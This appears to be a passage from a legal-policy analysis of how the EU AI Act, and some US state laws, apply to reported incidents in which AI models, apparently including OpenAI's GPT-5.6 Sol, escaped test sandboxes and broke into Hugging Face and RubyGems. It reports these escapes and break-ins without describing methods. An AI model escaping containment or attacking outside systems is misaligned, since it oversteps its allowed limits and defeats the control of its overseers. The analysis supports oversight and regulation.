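OpenAI did not send a formal report on another recently discovered incident, known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv added that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Commission has, however, published a template for these reports, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*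 explains.

American law would have required even less. According to Arnold and Llerena, California, New York and Illinois all use the same four categories of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face attack met every condition. However, California's law is clearer than the EU's on internal use, because it expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models that only they use.

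### What happened before 2 August

The escapes in May, the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's public admission all came before the Commission could enforce the rules. Developers' duties had applied since August 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol is too new to qualify for the extra time given to older models. OpenAI may therefore have broken the law in July, when the Commission could not yet fine it.

A fine for conduct that ended in July could be challenged, because EU law generally bars penalties that did not apply when the conduct took place. The Commission can avoid much of this problem by focusing on failures that continued afterwards. A risk assessment that was still inadequate in September would be a breach during the enforcement period, as would weak containment that a company had failed to repair or a report that it still owed.

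| Duty | Before 2 August 2026 | After 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | OpenAI continued the evaluation after the first escapes | Whether both companies revised their assessments and safeguards |
| Cybersecurity | The sandbox failed | Whether the companies repaired their test environments |
| Incident reporting | Any deadline for the Hugging Face report probably passed | Missing information, and any duty to report RubyGems |

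The Anthropic case may be simpler or harder, depending on its dates. Constantin and Bot Mutiny say only that it happened in the summer, so some of the conduct could have come before or after 2 August. Any false or incomplete answers to the autumn requests would be a separate offence, committed after that date.

The date of the original failure matters less if the Commission wants changes rather than punishment. It could accept binding commitments on how the companies isolate their tests, or order them to reduce risks, whatever the date.

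### What a ruling would settle

Even if the Commission opened proceedings, only the Court of Justice could finally decide whether the Act covers the break-ins. A company would first have to challenge the Commission's decision, and a ruling would probably take years.

How much a decision settled would depend on the case the Commission chose to bring. A decision about Sol alone would be the easiest to defend, and would establish that a developer remains responsible for tests of a model it already sells. This would be useful because companies keep testing and modifying their models after release, but they would learn almost nothing from it about their responsibility for models they have never released.

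A case about a model that was unreleased during the break-in but later went on sale would settle more. If the Court accepted that Article 55 covers such a model's earlier development, officials could examine the company's conduct from the first training run onwards. Developers would then need proper containment and records from the start, because any successful model might later come under review. But they could still avoid Article 55 by never offering the model in the EU.

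The Commission could test the main question only in a case about a model that stayed inside the company. If the Commission won, developers would have to assess risks and report incidents for their strongest internal models, and the Court would need to distinguish internal use from genuine research. Pistillo draws the line at the point where staff start using a model for ordinary work, which is a sensible option. It would exempt early experiments, but also any dangerous test run before that point.

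If the Commission lost, a developer could run a model more capable than anything on sale, with fewer safeguards, and have no obligations under Chapter V until it released the model. The EU would have to amend the Act to cover such models. It chose not to do so in the Digital Omnibus, which became law three days after OpenAI's announcement. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research. Andrš considers the question of whether the Act covers internal models especially important for systems that help create their successors, because much of that work may never involve a public release.

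If the Commission accepted commitments instead, both sides could avoid the question, and the next developer whose unreleased model escaped could raise the same defence.
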